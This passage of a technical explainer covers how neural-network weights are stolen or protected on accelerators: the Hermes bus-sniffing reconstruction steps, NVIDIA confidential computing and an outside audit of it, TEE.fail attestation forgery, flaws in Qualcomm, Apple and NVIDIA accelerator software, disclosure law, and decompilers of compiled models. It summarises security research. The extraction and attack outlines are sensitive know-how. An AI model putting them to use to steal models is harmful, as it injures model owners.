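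The researchers considered a company that sells its network inside a machine and charges the buyer a yearly fee. Even if the company encrypts the disk and locks down the software, the buyer can open the case and fit a protocol analyser, an instrument for debugging hardware, between the CPU and the GPU.

### Rebuilding a network from the bus

Most of the recorded bus traffic is useless to an attacker. Classifying one handwritten digit on one of the cards produced about 1.08 million packets, of which roughly 20,000 were useful. Packets also arrived out of order, and none contained the type of layer the GPU was running.

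Zhu and colleagues first ran networks they had chosen themselves. They repeatedly copied known data to the card and searched the recordings for it, and so found the header that marks each command. This header has nine 32-bit words. The third is an address in the card's memory, the fifth is the amount of data and the ninth is the type of command.

The researchers then had to link the recorded commands to the network's layers. A GPU runs separate small programs for steps such as convolution. Most developers take these programs from NVIDIA's standard library, so the machine code for a convolution is much the same in every customer's network. NVIDIA's profiler, a tool for finding slow code, lists the programs in the order they run. The researchers could match that list to the recording and recognise each program's machine code without having to understand it.

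This gave them a dictionary of programs, layer types and the positions of each layer's settings. A convolution's filter size, for example, is in words 102 and 103 of the launch command's data on the GeForce GT 730, and in words 96 and 97 on the RTX 2080 Ti. With the dictionary, they could record an unfamiliar network and work backwards from each command that launches a program:

1. The command contains the program's address. An earlier transfer to that address contains the machine code, which the dictionary matches to a type of layer.
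2. The command's data includes the layer's settings, at positions listed in the dictionary.
3. The addresses of the inputs and outputs show how the layers connect.
4. Another address leads to the weights. If the card has copied them internally, the attacker follows the copy back to the transfer that brought them across the bus.

| Network | Layers | Learned numbers | Accuracy of original and copy | Minutes to rebuild |
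|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten-digit classifier | 8 | 544,522 | 98.25% | 5–11 |
| VGG16 (small photographs) | 60 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 11–17 |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 72 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 6–10 |

On all three GeForce cards tested, each copy scored exactly the same as its original on 10,000 test images. Each copy very likely gives the same answer as its original for every image, because the weights had crossed the bus as plain numbers, although equal scores alone don't prove this. The copies lacked only the dropout layers, which do nothing outside training.

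Recording the traffic for a single image was enough, provided that the recording also captured the weights on their way to the card. However, the networks were small, and the cards were consumer models, not data-centre ones. A 500 MB version of VGG16 produced slightly more traffic than the analyser's memory could hold, although Zhu and colleagues pointed to instruments with more memory. Attacking a new card or software library would also require new dictionary entries. A thief could make these using their own card of the same type, and the entries would work against any customer who used the same software.

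The researchers doubted that hiding the format better would be enough. Scrambling commands or changing headers would make an attacker's work harder. Encryption would be a stronger defence, but the GPUs of the time lacked the hardware for it.

### Extending protection from the processor to the GPU

Hopper added that hardware. Its confidential computing mode relies on a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The cloud company still controls the rest of the server.

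The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so data has to pass through memory outside it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that software in the virtual machine encrypts the data and puts it in a "bounce buffer", an area of memory that the server's operator can read. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way.

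Before sending a model to the machine, the model's owner can check the machine through attestation, in which a device produces a signed report of its hardware and firmware. NVIDIA builds a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture, and certificates link that key to NVIDIA. The report contains fingerprints (cryptographic hashes) of the GPU's firmware and settings, which verification software compares with NVIDIA's list of approved values.

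The owner can keep the model encrypted until this check succeeds. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* explains that the virtual machine receives secrets such as the model's decryption key only after a verification service has checked the GPU's report together with the processor's. An operator who copies the model from the disk or records the bus traffic gets encrypted data.

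### A secret format and a secret key

The same block of weights crosses the bus in both cases. Without encryption, anyone who knows NVIDIA's command format can find the block and read it. In confidential mode, the GPU and the virtual machine use AES-GCM, a public encryption standard, with a 256-bit key. Its encryption step is:

C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

P is the original data and C is what crosses the bus. S is a stream of bits calculated from the secret key K and a number called the initialisation vector (IV). ⊕ means each 1 in S flips the corresponding bit of P.

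Suppose that four bits of a weight are 0101 and the stream is 1100. The bus carries 1001. The GPU calculates the same stream, flips the same bits and gets 0101 back. An observer who sees 1001 but doesn't know the stream can't tell which of the 16 possible values it represents, even if they know that the bits belong to the third filter of a convolution.

The IV has to change with every message. If two messages used the same stream, combining them would cancel it out:

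C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

The observer would then know which bits of the two messages differed. NVIDIA's system therefore increments the IV and replaces the key before the IV values run out. Each message also has an authentication tag, which the receiver uses to detect any alteration.

A decoded format helps an attacker with every model that uses it, as Hermes's dictionary did, but a stolen session key exposes only the traffic it encrypted. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU and virtual machine keys are temporary, and the system destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets.

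This kind of encryption doesn't hide how much data crosses the bus or when. It also protects only what the software encrypts, which is hard to check when much of the software is closed-source.

### Reviewing a system without its specifications

Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University carried out that check on an H100 as far as they could. They published the work in 2025 as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* and later retitled it *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*. They had no full specification, so they combined NVIDIA's patents, talks and forum posts with experiments on the open-source part of the driver.

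They changed the driver to log the messages it sent to the GPU and used NVIDIA's software development kit to decode 1,588 types of command. They also read the shared memory from outside the virtual machine, as a dishonest cloud operator could. They replaced OpenSSL, the open-source encryption library that CUDA calls, with their own version to learn which keys CUDA used.

Much of the design worked as NVIDIA had described. The driver and the GPU agree on a master secret and derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. When the researchers read all 4.2 million positions in the GPU's control registers, a firewall made 99.78% of them return zero.

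But 1,042 positions still returned other values. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most of its registers do, so Gu and colleagues couldn't judge whether it was safe to leave these readable. They asked NVIDIA to explain what the registers are for and why operators need them.

They divided the traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU into six paths and looked for leaks in each.

| Path | What they found |
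|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's control processor | Encrypted contents, but readable and alterable queue information |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Transfer times that reveal something about size |
| Reports of memory errors | One exposed counter, with low risk |
| Automatic sharing of memory between CPU and GPU | Unprotected queue pointers and completion signals in the set-up channel |
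| Erasing GPU memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals |
| CUDA programs and their data | Unknown, because the software is closed |

The first weakness is the most serious of those they could examine. The driver encrypts each command's contents but leaves the surrounding labels readable, including the positions of the next commands to read and write. An operator could watch these labels and perhaps change the positions, making the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. The labels are easy to find in the server's memory because the table that lists them begins with the table's own address.

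The timing leak gives much coarser information. In 4,394 recorded transfers, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes. This difference might help an observer follow what a program is doing, but it doesn't reveal any of the model's weights.

None of the experiments recovered a model, a prompt or a key from the encrypted traffic. For a developer worried about theft, that is a far better result than Hermes. But the sixth path carries the model's weights and the user's data, and Gu and colleagues could verify less about it than about the other paths. They saw CUDA request keys and call encryption functions, but did not see everything it did with them. They call their account of how CUDA protects these transfers "reasoned speculation".

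They also couldn't settle some basic questions about the hardware, such as which security processor produces the attestation report. NVIDIA's patents describe one processor doing this, while an NVIDIA presentation suggests another. The difference doesn't affect users, but it shows that outsiders can confirm little about the hardware.

The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't give NVIDIA's reply. It does note an improvement in newer drivers, which have dedicated keys for erasing memory, whereas an earlier version reused a key from another task. One of the new keys is still unused, and the researchers think NVIDIA may intend it for encrypting the commands that remain readable.

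### Blackwell and the cost of encryption

Large models often need several GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink connections. Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted in its eight-GPU confidential mode, but Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts it. Blackwell can also support direct encrypted access to the virtual machine's memory, which would remove the need for the bounce buffer. Processors, drivers and operating systems must support this access too, and in early 2026 both generations still used bounce buffers.

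NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance with confidential computing turned on. In its own test of a large language model on Blackwell B300 GPUs, throughput fell by 1.0% to 7.5%, with an average loss of about 3.9%. Only two of the 14 configurations kept 98% or more. Two outside teams found that the slowdown depends heavily on the software.

| Test | Hardware | Running a model | Training a model |
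|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | Not tested |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% less throughput if well configured, 30–40% less on some standard software | About 10–13% slower |
| Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* | B300 | From about 1% to over 100% more time per token | 21–30% less throughput |

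Confidential computing adds almost no overhead to the arithmetic inside the GPU, because the GPU works on decrypted data. Asad and Grunseid say the weights are also encrypted in GPU memory, but Verma and Drean say they are not. Gu and colleagues say the same as Verma and Drean, and explain that the memory is in the same package as the processor and that NVIDIA's design assumes nobody will open the package and probe the connections inside.

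Most of the delay on a single GPU comes from sending it commands. Asad and Grunseid measured about 12 microseconds of extra time per command. One program sent about 185 commands for each step of generating text, which predicts:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured time rose from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. Developers can avoid most of this increase by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it with a single command. In a simplified test, doing so reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

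Some of the remaining slowdown is harder to explain. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil runs all its models in this mode, found that each exchange between GPUs took roughly 10 to 15 microseconds longer. The delay was about the same on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt those exchanges, so encryption can't be the main cause. They traced the delay to a fixed set-up step in NVIDIA's closed firmware but couldn't trace it further.

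### Forged attestation

The strongest attack on this arrangement targets the main processor's memory rather than the GPU's encryption. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe placing a device between a server's memory modules and their slots to observe the encrypted data passing through. They built the device from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

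Intel's and AMD's servers encrypt memory differently from the way NVIDIA encrypts the bus. The result depends on the key, the memory address and the data, but not on a number that changes each time:

C = E(K, address, P)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical. An attacker can't decrypt them but can notice the repetition and, with enough knowledge of the program, work out the values. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this as a major cause of two 2025 attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. Intel's older system for personal computers varied the encryption with every write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave this up when it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

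The researchers used these repetitions to extract a key that Intel's processors use to authenticate their attestation reports. They could then sign reports for software running without any protection, and these reports still passed verification at Intel's highest trust level.

This also undermined NVIDIA's attestation, although the researchers didn't break the GPU's key. They presented a genuine GPU report from a different computer as if it were theirs. Intel's documentation on GPU attestation helps explain how this is possible. Intel's service collects separate evidence for the virtual machine and the GPU, and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA for checking. A genuine virtual machine would confirm that its GPU is attached and in the right mode. But once an attacker can forge the virtual machine's report, nothing reliable links the GPU's report to the computer that will receive the model.

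If the owner relies on those reports and releases the decryption key, the attacker gets the whole model without needing to know NVIDIA's command format.

The companies disagree about whether their products should resist such attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against devices on both the PCIe bus and the main memory as a goal of NVIDIA's system. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD to protect the main memory, but Intel (2025) repeated after TEE.fail that it considers these physical attacks out of scope. AMD takes the same position and plans no firmware update, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

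The practical defence is to know where the machine is. Some services now check that a processor is in a recognised data centre, or accept only processors on a list. This is reasonable for a company that rents GPUs from a large cloud provider, whose staff would have to carry out or permit the attack. It is much less useful in the case Zhu and colleagues described, where the buyer keeps the machine and has the opportunity and a reason to steal the model. NVIDIA now markets the technology for that kind of use too, advertising protection for leading developers' models on cloud and enterprise infrastructure on its *Confidential AI Solutions* page.

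Encrypting the bus also does not change the chip's own emissions. BarraCUDA used such emissions to recover weights from NVIDIA's smaller Jetson boards. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the system does not aim to stop "sophisticated physical attacks".

### Closed firmware and the customer's need to check it

NVIDIA doesn't explain in its white paper why it keeps its GPU firmware closed. Commercial reasons are plausible, because the control processor's firmware manages the whole GPU as well as its security, and publishing it could help competitors. Habana's developer had a similar fear about his company's compiler. NVIDIA may also worry that attackers would find flaws faster if they had the source code.

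The protection doesn't depend on keeping the firmware code secret. The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and this works just as well if everyone can read the code. NVIDIA's signing key, the private key in each GPU and the temporary keys for each session do have to stay secret. Confidential mode also switches off the GPU's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing. Hiding these measurements doesn't require hiding the firmware's design.

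Customers have to trust NVIDIA a great deal, because it writes and signs the firmware, publishes the list of approved fingerprints and runs a service that checks reports against the list. A successful check shows that the GPU is running the firmware NVIDIA released, but not that the firmware is free of mistakes. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, likewise explains that attestation on processors proves which code the machine loaded, not that the code is correct.

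This may be acceptable to a customer who mainly fears the cloud company, since NVIDIA has little obvious reason to help an operator steal models. Mistakes are the greater concern. Gu and colleagues found several kinds of unprotected information in the paths they could examine, and it would be surprising if the closed software had no similar flaws. Most customers could not search for them, but an attacker with enough money could, and could keep the findings secret.

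NVIDIA could meet much of this need without opening everything. It could publish its encryption and attestation code separately from its performance code, or give independent reviewers access to both and let them publish their findings. Google has already published security reviews of similar technology, Intel's TDX and AMD's security processor. Documenting the 1,042 readable registers would be a much smaller step and would answer a specific question that outside researchers have asked.

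## Security flaws in closed accelerator software and the limits on looking for them

Researchers have found flaws in closed software for Qualcomm's, Apple's and NVIDIA's accelerators, often with fairly simple tests, although companies may hope that closed code makes flaws harder for attackers to find. The companies then had to fix the code themselves because nobody else could. Closed code still limited Gu and colleagues, who could check NVIDIA's confidential computing mode only where its code was open.

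### Qualcomm's signal processors

Qualcomm's Snapdragon phone chips contain Hexagon digital signal processors, which handle sound, camera images and neural network calculations. The security company Check Point announced its discovery of vulnerabilities in these processors in *Over 400 vulnerabilities on Qualcomm’s Snapdragon chip threaten mobile phones’ usability worldwide* (2020). Makkaveev (2021) published the technical account nine months later in *Pwn2Own Qualcomm DSP*.

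The processor's operating system and most of the libraries that run on it are proprietary. The processor accepts only code that Qualcomm has signed, with a limited exception on two chips. An ordinary Android app can't run its own code there, but it can call the libraries that Qualcomm and the phone's manufacturer have installed.

Makkaveev ran these libraries on a PC using QEMU, an open-source emulator that lets one kind of processor run programs written for another. A tool called a fuzzer then fed them large numbers of altered inputs and checked for crashes. It tracked which parts of the code each input reached so that it could concentrate on inputs that reached new ones. Every library Makkaveev chose to test crashed, and one computer-vision library produced hundreds of different crashes.

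QEMU gained support for Hexagon only at the end of 2019, and Check Point had to fix many bugs in it before it could run real libraries. Qualcomm's *November 2020 Security Bulletin* (2020) dates Check Point's first report to 12 February 2020. If the researchers needed so little time once an emulator existed, the lack of one was probably much of what had made flaws hard to find.

Most of the crashes came from code that Qualcomm's public development kit, the Hexagon SDK, generates automatically to pass data between the phone's main processor and the signal processor. This code checked the length of incoming data but treated it as a signed number. A very large 32-bit length therefore counted as negative and passed a test that rejected only lengths that were too big. The library could then read or write outside the memory reserved for the data.

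The kit put the same faulty check into libraries from Qualcomm, phone manufacturers and other developers, even when the developers' own code had no errors. Correcting the kit wouldn't fix libraries it had already produced. Their owners would have to generate, compile, sign and distribute them again. A neural network compiler could similarly spread a defect to every model that customers compile with it.

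One of the affected libraries, hexagon_nn, is open-source and used for neural networks. Anyone with the kit could read the code it generated for hexagon_nn, and Makkaveev says some of the flaws are easy to spot there. Those flaws were still present in 2020, so making code readable evidently doesn't ensure that anyone reads it carefully.

Makkaveev also found that the processor checked whether Qualcomm had signed a library, but not whether the library was up to date or meant for that phone. It would therefore accept an old version with a known flaw even after the manufacturer had installed a corrected one.

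Check Point and Qualcomm don't say when the flaws first appeared. Qualcomm's list of affected products includes the Snapdragon 820, which reached phones in 2016, so some of the faulty code may have been at least four years old.

To show that the flaws were serious, Makkaveev used one of them to run unsigned code on the signal processor in phones from several manufacturers, including Samsung, Google and Sony. Malicious code running there could interfere with camera video. It would also be well hidden, because antivirus programs don't scan Hexagon code.

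### Apple's Neural Engine driver

Wish Wu, a researcher at Ant Group who was not involved in NeuroScope, began studying the Neural Engine through Face ID, Apple's face-recognition system. According to the abstract in InfoconDB's *Apple Neural Engine Internal* (2021), the firmware of the iPhone's security processor contained a readable copy of the key to the Face ID network's encrypted weights, so the encryption did not protect them. The network's structure was harder to recover because the firmware expressed it as writes to hardware registers that Apple hasn't documented.

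Wu looked for the registers' meanings in the software that Apple provides for ordinary apps, which contained a lot of unused debugging code. This work led to a disassembler for compiled models and to some security tests. *Apple Neural Engine Internal*, Wu's slides for a talk at Black Hat Asia in May 2021, reports three crashes in the Core ML compiler, which Apple had not yet fixed. Changing one byte of a compiled model also crashed the iPhone's kernel by making it read outside the intended memory.

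Wu made that change from inside one of Apple's system services, where ordinary apps have no access. The change showed that the kernel trusted compiled models too much, but not that an attacker could get a damaged model to the kernel. Wu predicted further flaws in the compilers, in the code that reads model files, and in communication between the system service, the driver and the firmware.

Mohamed Ghannam's 2022 findings fit this prediction well. *Vulnerability Research Digest* (Plaskett, 2022) says that he found a significant number of flaws in different parts of the system, including writes outside the intended memory, missing checks on positions in a list, and integer overflows, in which a number is too large for the space reserved for it. Ghannam's project page *WeightBufs*, published under the name simo36, lists four flaws that an attacker could combine to read and write the kernel's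 memory. Three were in kernel code that handles a compiled model's weights and related data. The fourth allowed a compiled model to bypass the system service's signature check, which had made Wu's one-byte test seem far from a real attack.

Ghannam says the kernel flaws affected every version of iOS 15, which Apple released in September 2021. Apple's records differ slightly, listing one of the fixes in iOS 15.6 and another in 15.7. Neither account establishes whether the flaws existed before iOS 15.

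Apple has continued to fix flaws in this software. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-1262 · Apple · Neural Engine+8* (2024) records one from January 2024 that could let an app run code with kernel privileges. Underhill (2025), in *Apple Patches Major iOS and iPadOS Flaws in Critical Update*, lists the Neural Engine among the components Apple fixed in iOS 26.1.

Apple also seems to have reduced the number of programs that can reach the driver. Wu's slides show apps calling three of the driver's functions directly. Bryngelson's chapter *Kernel driver and IOKit ABI* (2026) finds that only two of Apple's own programs can open the driver, and that every app must go through a system service. Wu studied iPhones and Bryngelson studied Macs, so the comparison isn't exact. Makkaveev describes a similar restriction on Google's Pixel phones, where other companies' apps can't access Qualcomm's driver.

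Apple's restriction matters because the Neural Engine has little protection beyond its driver. In *Security and isolation* (2026), Bryngelson explains that the engine's firmware checks only a program's structure and limits, so the driver has to make every other check.

### NVIDIA's tools for reading GPU programs

The flaws in NVIDIA's software were in cuobjdump and nvdisasm, tools that analysts use to turn compiled GPU programs into readable text. NVIDIA distributes both without their source code. Horvath and colleagues used cuobjdump to work out the order of a GPU's calculations before recovering weights from the GPU's emissions.

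Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, ran a fuzzer on cuobjdump and nvdisasm for a month and found six flaws in cuobjdump and three in nvdisasm. Seven were reads outside the intended memory and two were integer overflows. An attacker would have to persuade someone to open a malicious file with one of the tools, and the usual result would be a crash or a small leak of data. Unit 42 rates their severity at 2.8 to 3.3 out of 10, although the description of one flaw also lists running the attacker's code as a possible result.

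Security researchers are more likely than most people to open a suspicious GPU program in these tools. Unit 42 doesn't say how long the flaws had existed.

It hadn't found all the flaws. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), published that September, covers 11 more in the CUDA Toolkit, again including flaws in both cuobjdump and nvdisasm. NVD's *CVE-2025-23255 Detail* describes another out-of-bounds read in cuobjdump. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23338* describes a write outside the intended memory in nvdisasm and refers to a report from Talos, Cisco's research team. The UAE Cyber Security Council also warned of a flaw with a severity score of 7.3 in Nsight Systems, NVIDIA's tool for measuring performance.

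### How the fixes reached users

| | Qualcomm | Apple (iOS 16 fixes) | NVIDIA (Unit 42's findings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers reported the flaws | 12–21 February 2020 | Not published | October 2024 |
| Company supplied a fix | By November 2020 | 12 September 2022 | 18 February 2025 |
| Company listed the flaws publicly | 2 November 2020 | 27 October 2022 | February 2025 |
| Who had to act next | Phone manufacturers, then owners | Owners | Developers |

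Qualcomm took about five months to notify phone manufacturers, which it did on 24 July 2020. Check Point announced its findings two weeks later but withheld the details because manufacturers didn't yet have a complete solution. Check Point argued that manufacturers find such flaws very hard to fix because the chipmaker has to address them first. Makkaveev says that Qualcomm's November update fixed everything. In its bulletin, Qualcomm "strongly recommended" that manufacturers pass on the most serious fixes, but the bulletin doesn't show how many phones received them.

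Apple makes both the chip and the operating system, so it can send a fix straight to every supported device, but it has been slower to describe what it fixed. Apple (2022) added four Neural Engine flaws to its list of iOS 16 security fixes on 27 October, 45 days after releasing the update, and credited all four to Ghannam. Three of them could have let an app run code with the kernel's privileges. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 15.7 and iPadOS 15.7* (2022) lists two of the four for the older system but doesn't explain whether the other two affected it.

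One flaw in Ghannam's set took longer to be published. Apple fixed it in iOS 15.6 in July, but Rapid7's *OS X update for Apple Neural Engine (CVE-2022-32948)* (2022) dates its publication to 10 November. Apple's descriptions of flaws often lacked detail. In its notice for iOS 15.6, Apple (2022) wrote that the signature flaw could let an app "break out of its sandbox", meaning the restrictions that separate the app from the rest of the phone, but did not mention signatures or compiled models.

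Delaying publication of a flaw's details gives people time to install an update before attackers learn where to look. This works less well against anyone who compares the software before and after the fix. *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers from Baidu's security laboratory found a new Neural Engine flaw while studying Apple's fix for one of Ghannam's.

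They found a new flaw in Samsung's accelerator software in much the same way. Samsung had repaired an earlier flaw by adding checks on the data that the phone's main processor sends to the accelerator. But one value stayed in memory shared by both processors, so another program could change it after the kernel checked it and before the accelerator's firmware read it again. This kind of mistake is easy to make wherever two processors share memory. Zhang and colleagues identify a similar one in Apple's driver, which Apple (2022) fixed in iOS 16.1.

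Qualcomm was still repairing such mistakes in 2026. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-25260* (2026) and *CVE-2026-25271* (2026), published in June and July, describe two in the software that serves its signal processors. Three other flaws in Qualcomm's signal-processor software became public in May and June. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-47407* (2026) describes memory corruption when the processor starts a new task. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-25258* (2026) and *CVE-2026-25259* describe a read and a write outside the intended memory. No attacks using either are known. All five flaws have a severity score of 7.8.

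### Why the number of flaws settles little

The number of flaws Check Point found depends on how one counts them. In the title of its announcement, Check Point claimed more than 400 vulnerabilities. Makkaveev more carefully reports about 400 distinct crashes in dozens of libraries, and traces them largely to the faulty development kit. Qualcomm assigned six CVE numbers, which identify flaws in a public catalogue. It assigned none to the flaws in the processor's own drivers, although Makkaveev had successfully exploited several of them in tests. Check Point had a reason to prefer the largest figure, since the announcement promotes its phone security product.

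Qualcomm's bulletin of November 2020 lists 17 flaws in proprietary code and three in open-source code. The proprietary flaws are spread across the modem, video, Bluetooth and other components, while the open-source ones are all in Wi-Fi software. These counts don't show that the proprietary code is less secure, because the bulletin doesn't give the amount of code in each group or the effort that went into searching it.

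Qualcomm also marks 11 of the 17 proprietary flaws as internal discoveries. A company that searches its own code thoroughly will publish more flaws than one that doesn't, and its customers will be safer. The credits are doubtful, however, because Check Point lists two of those 11 among its own findings, including the problem with outdated libraries that Makkaveev describes.

Open drivers have serious flaws too. Another Qualcomm bulletin lists a flaw in the company's signal-processor service among the open-source issues. Zhang and colleagues found flaws in the Linux drivers for Qualcomm's and Samsung's neural accelerators, and the source code of such drivers is public. Attackers had already used one of the Samsung flaws against real phones.

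A fair comparison would run the same fuzzer for the same time on an open and a closed driver for similar chips. It would count distinct causes of crashes instead of total crashes, adjust for the size of each driver, and record how long fixes took. There doesn't seem to be a published study like this for accelerators.

In these three cases, closed source code didn't keep determined researchers out, but it did limit who could make and check the repairs. Qualcomm's bulletin links to the corrected code for open-source flaws, so a phone manufacturer can examine the change or apply it independently, but it gives only a sentence or two of description for proprietary flaws. Qualcomm's *March 2026 Security Bulletin* (2026) does the same.

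### Licences and copyright law

Outsiders can check a fix to closed-source software only by testing the software or reverse engineering it, and licences often restrict this. Apple's macOS licence forbids users to decompile or reverse engineer the system, except where the law overrides the ban. NVIDIA's CUDA Toolkit licence contains a similar ban. Decompiling a driver would plainly fall under such a term, but Unit 42's tests may not have, because a fuzzer only supplies files and observes what happens.

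In the United States, a licence's ban on reverse engineering can be binding even where copyright law alone would permit it. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced such a ban and held that copyright law did not override it.

Section 1201 of US copyright law separately forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, and encryption of a device's firmware can be such a lock. The Library of Congress grants temporary exemptions every three years, and one has covered good-faith security research since 2016. The current version, adopted in October 2024, lasts until October 2027. It requires researchers to have acquired the device lawfully or have its owner's permission, to take care to avoid harming anyone, and to use the results mainly to improve security.

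This exemption doesn't override a licence, allow researchers to distribute tools for bypassing locks, or protect them from computer crime laws. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but companies can still sue.

Section 1201 would probably not apply to work like De Azambuja's, which compared unencrypted Edge TPU files, because an unpublished format is not in itself an access control. It is more likely to apply to someone who decrypts a Core ML model. The exemption covers "computer programs", and a researcher who relied on it might have to argue that a file of weights is one. In 2024, the Library of Congress also declined to create an exemption for research into bias and similar faults in AI models.

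European Union law gives users firmer rights, mainly for purposes other than finding security flaws. Under the Software Directive of 2009, a lawful user may observe, study and test how a program works while using it normally. A user may also decompile the parts needed to make an independent program work with it, if the necessary information isn't readily available elsewhere. A licence can't remove either right. The developer of an open accelerator driver may therefore be in a stronger legal position than a security researcher who decompiles the same software. However, the directive restricts what the developer may do with the results, including sharing them for other purposes.

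The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Top System v. Belgian State* (2021) that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors that affect its operation. A licence may set conditions on such correction but can't rule it out. It is less clear whether the ruling covers searching for security flaws in a program that otherwise works.

### Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

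The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on manufacturers instead of giving rights to researchers. It became law in December 2024 and covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to other devices or networks, including components sold separately. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market.

A manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. These reports go to a national cybersecurity team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

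The Samsung flaw that attackers used would be covered if it were discovered today, but the flaws Unit 42 found would be covered only if NVIDIA learned of an attack that used them.

Most of the Act's other requirements begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to repair flaws without delay, provide security updates for at least five years in most cases, and give researchers a way to report problems. Once an update is available, they will have to publicly describe what it fixed. In justified cases they may wait until users have had a chance to install the update, so a gap like Apple's 45 days might still be lawful.

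A phone manufacturer that finds a flaw in a chip supplier's software will have to report it to the supplier. This could help with defects like the one in Qualcomm's development kit, which affected many companies' products. But the Act doesn't require the supplier to publish its source code, so the phone manufacturer may still have to wait for the supplier to fix the flaw.

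## Obfuscated model binaries: secrecy added on purpose

Developers can obfuscate a compiled model before shipping it if they want more protection than a chip maker's unpublished format offers. Most research on this uses models compiled for ordinary processors with TVM or Glow, two open-source compilers. These processors' instruction sets are public, so any secrecy has to come from the obfuscation. The best tools now stop existing decompilers from recovering most of a model, though one of them makes the model dozens of times slower. Hiding the weights protects much less against an attacker who only wants to make the model fail.

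### What an unprotected program reveals

*Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several features of compiled networks that help an analyst. Each operator usually has its own function, which receives the addresses of the operator's inputs, weights and outputs. The program also runs almost the same code for every input, so a single run on random numbers reaches nearly all the code.

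A convolution normally finishes one output before starting the next, so an analyst can learn a lot from the first output alone. For a small filter on a small image, it might be:

out₀ = in₀ × w₀ + in₁ × w₁ + in₃ × w₂ + in₄ × w₃

There are four weights, so the filter is probably 2×2. The input positions jump from 1 to 3 where the filter's second row begins, which means each row of the image has three numbers.

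Functions also look alike from one network to the next. *FlatD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that the softmax functions TVM produced for two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50, were almost identical.

The first decompilers for these programs used such similarities. *Learn to Reverse DNNs from AI Programs Automatically* (2022) presents NNReverse, which recovers a model's structure by matching each function to the most similar one in a collection of known functions. DnD (2022) runs each function on symbols instead of numbers to work out its formula, then compares the formula with templates. It recovers the weights as well as the structure. BTD (2023) identifies operators with a trained classifier and recovers the rest from recordings of the running program, but it works only on x86 processors.

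BTD's classifier was weaker than it had seemed. NeuroDeX reports that 57.9% of the classifier's training examples for TVM also appeared in its test set. When retrained without the overlap, the classifier had an average accuracy on six networks of about 55% to 80%, depending on the compiler and settings.

### Decompiling with a language model

NeuroDeX identifies operators without needing a classifier trained for each compiler version. It first decompiles each function with the free tool Ghidra. Functions compiled by TVM check the dimensions of the data they receive, so NeuroDeX can read these dimensions from the code, and they are often enough to identify an operator. If several candidates remain, a language model (GPT-4o in the main tests) chooses among them based on the code.

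NeuroDeX also uses the language model to identify some of the settings. An average-pooling function that repeatedly multiplies by 0.020408, or 1/49, is averaging 49 numbers, so its patches are 7×7. For max pooling, NeuroDeX tries different patch sizes on a recorded input until the result matches the recorded output exactly. Like NeuroScope, it uses shared memory addresses to find the connections between operators. It then copies the weights out of memory.

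Compilers often speed up a network by merging a convolution with the addition and ReLU that follow it. NeuroDeX handles this by tracking each extra input through the running program until it reaches the first multiplication or addition.

NeuroDeX's developers tested it on 96 programs compiled from 12 image networks, using different compiler versions and optimisation levels, for two kinds of processor. It identified 99.22% of operators in TVM programs and 97.62% in Glow programs. Recovering the operators and their settings took between 41 seconds and about five minutes in the timed tests. After the developers corrected the errors, the copies of nearly all 88 unquantised programs gave the same labels and confidence scores as the originals.

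A person had to make some of those corrections. Half of the errors in identifying operators followed no pattern, and the developers fixed them by reading the decompiled code. In another case, the language model inferred a patch width of 17 instead of 13 from a multiplication by 1/169.

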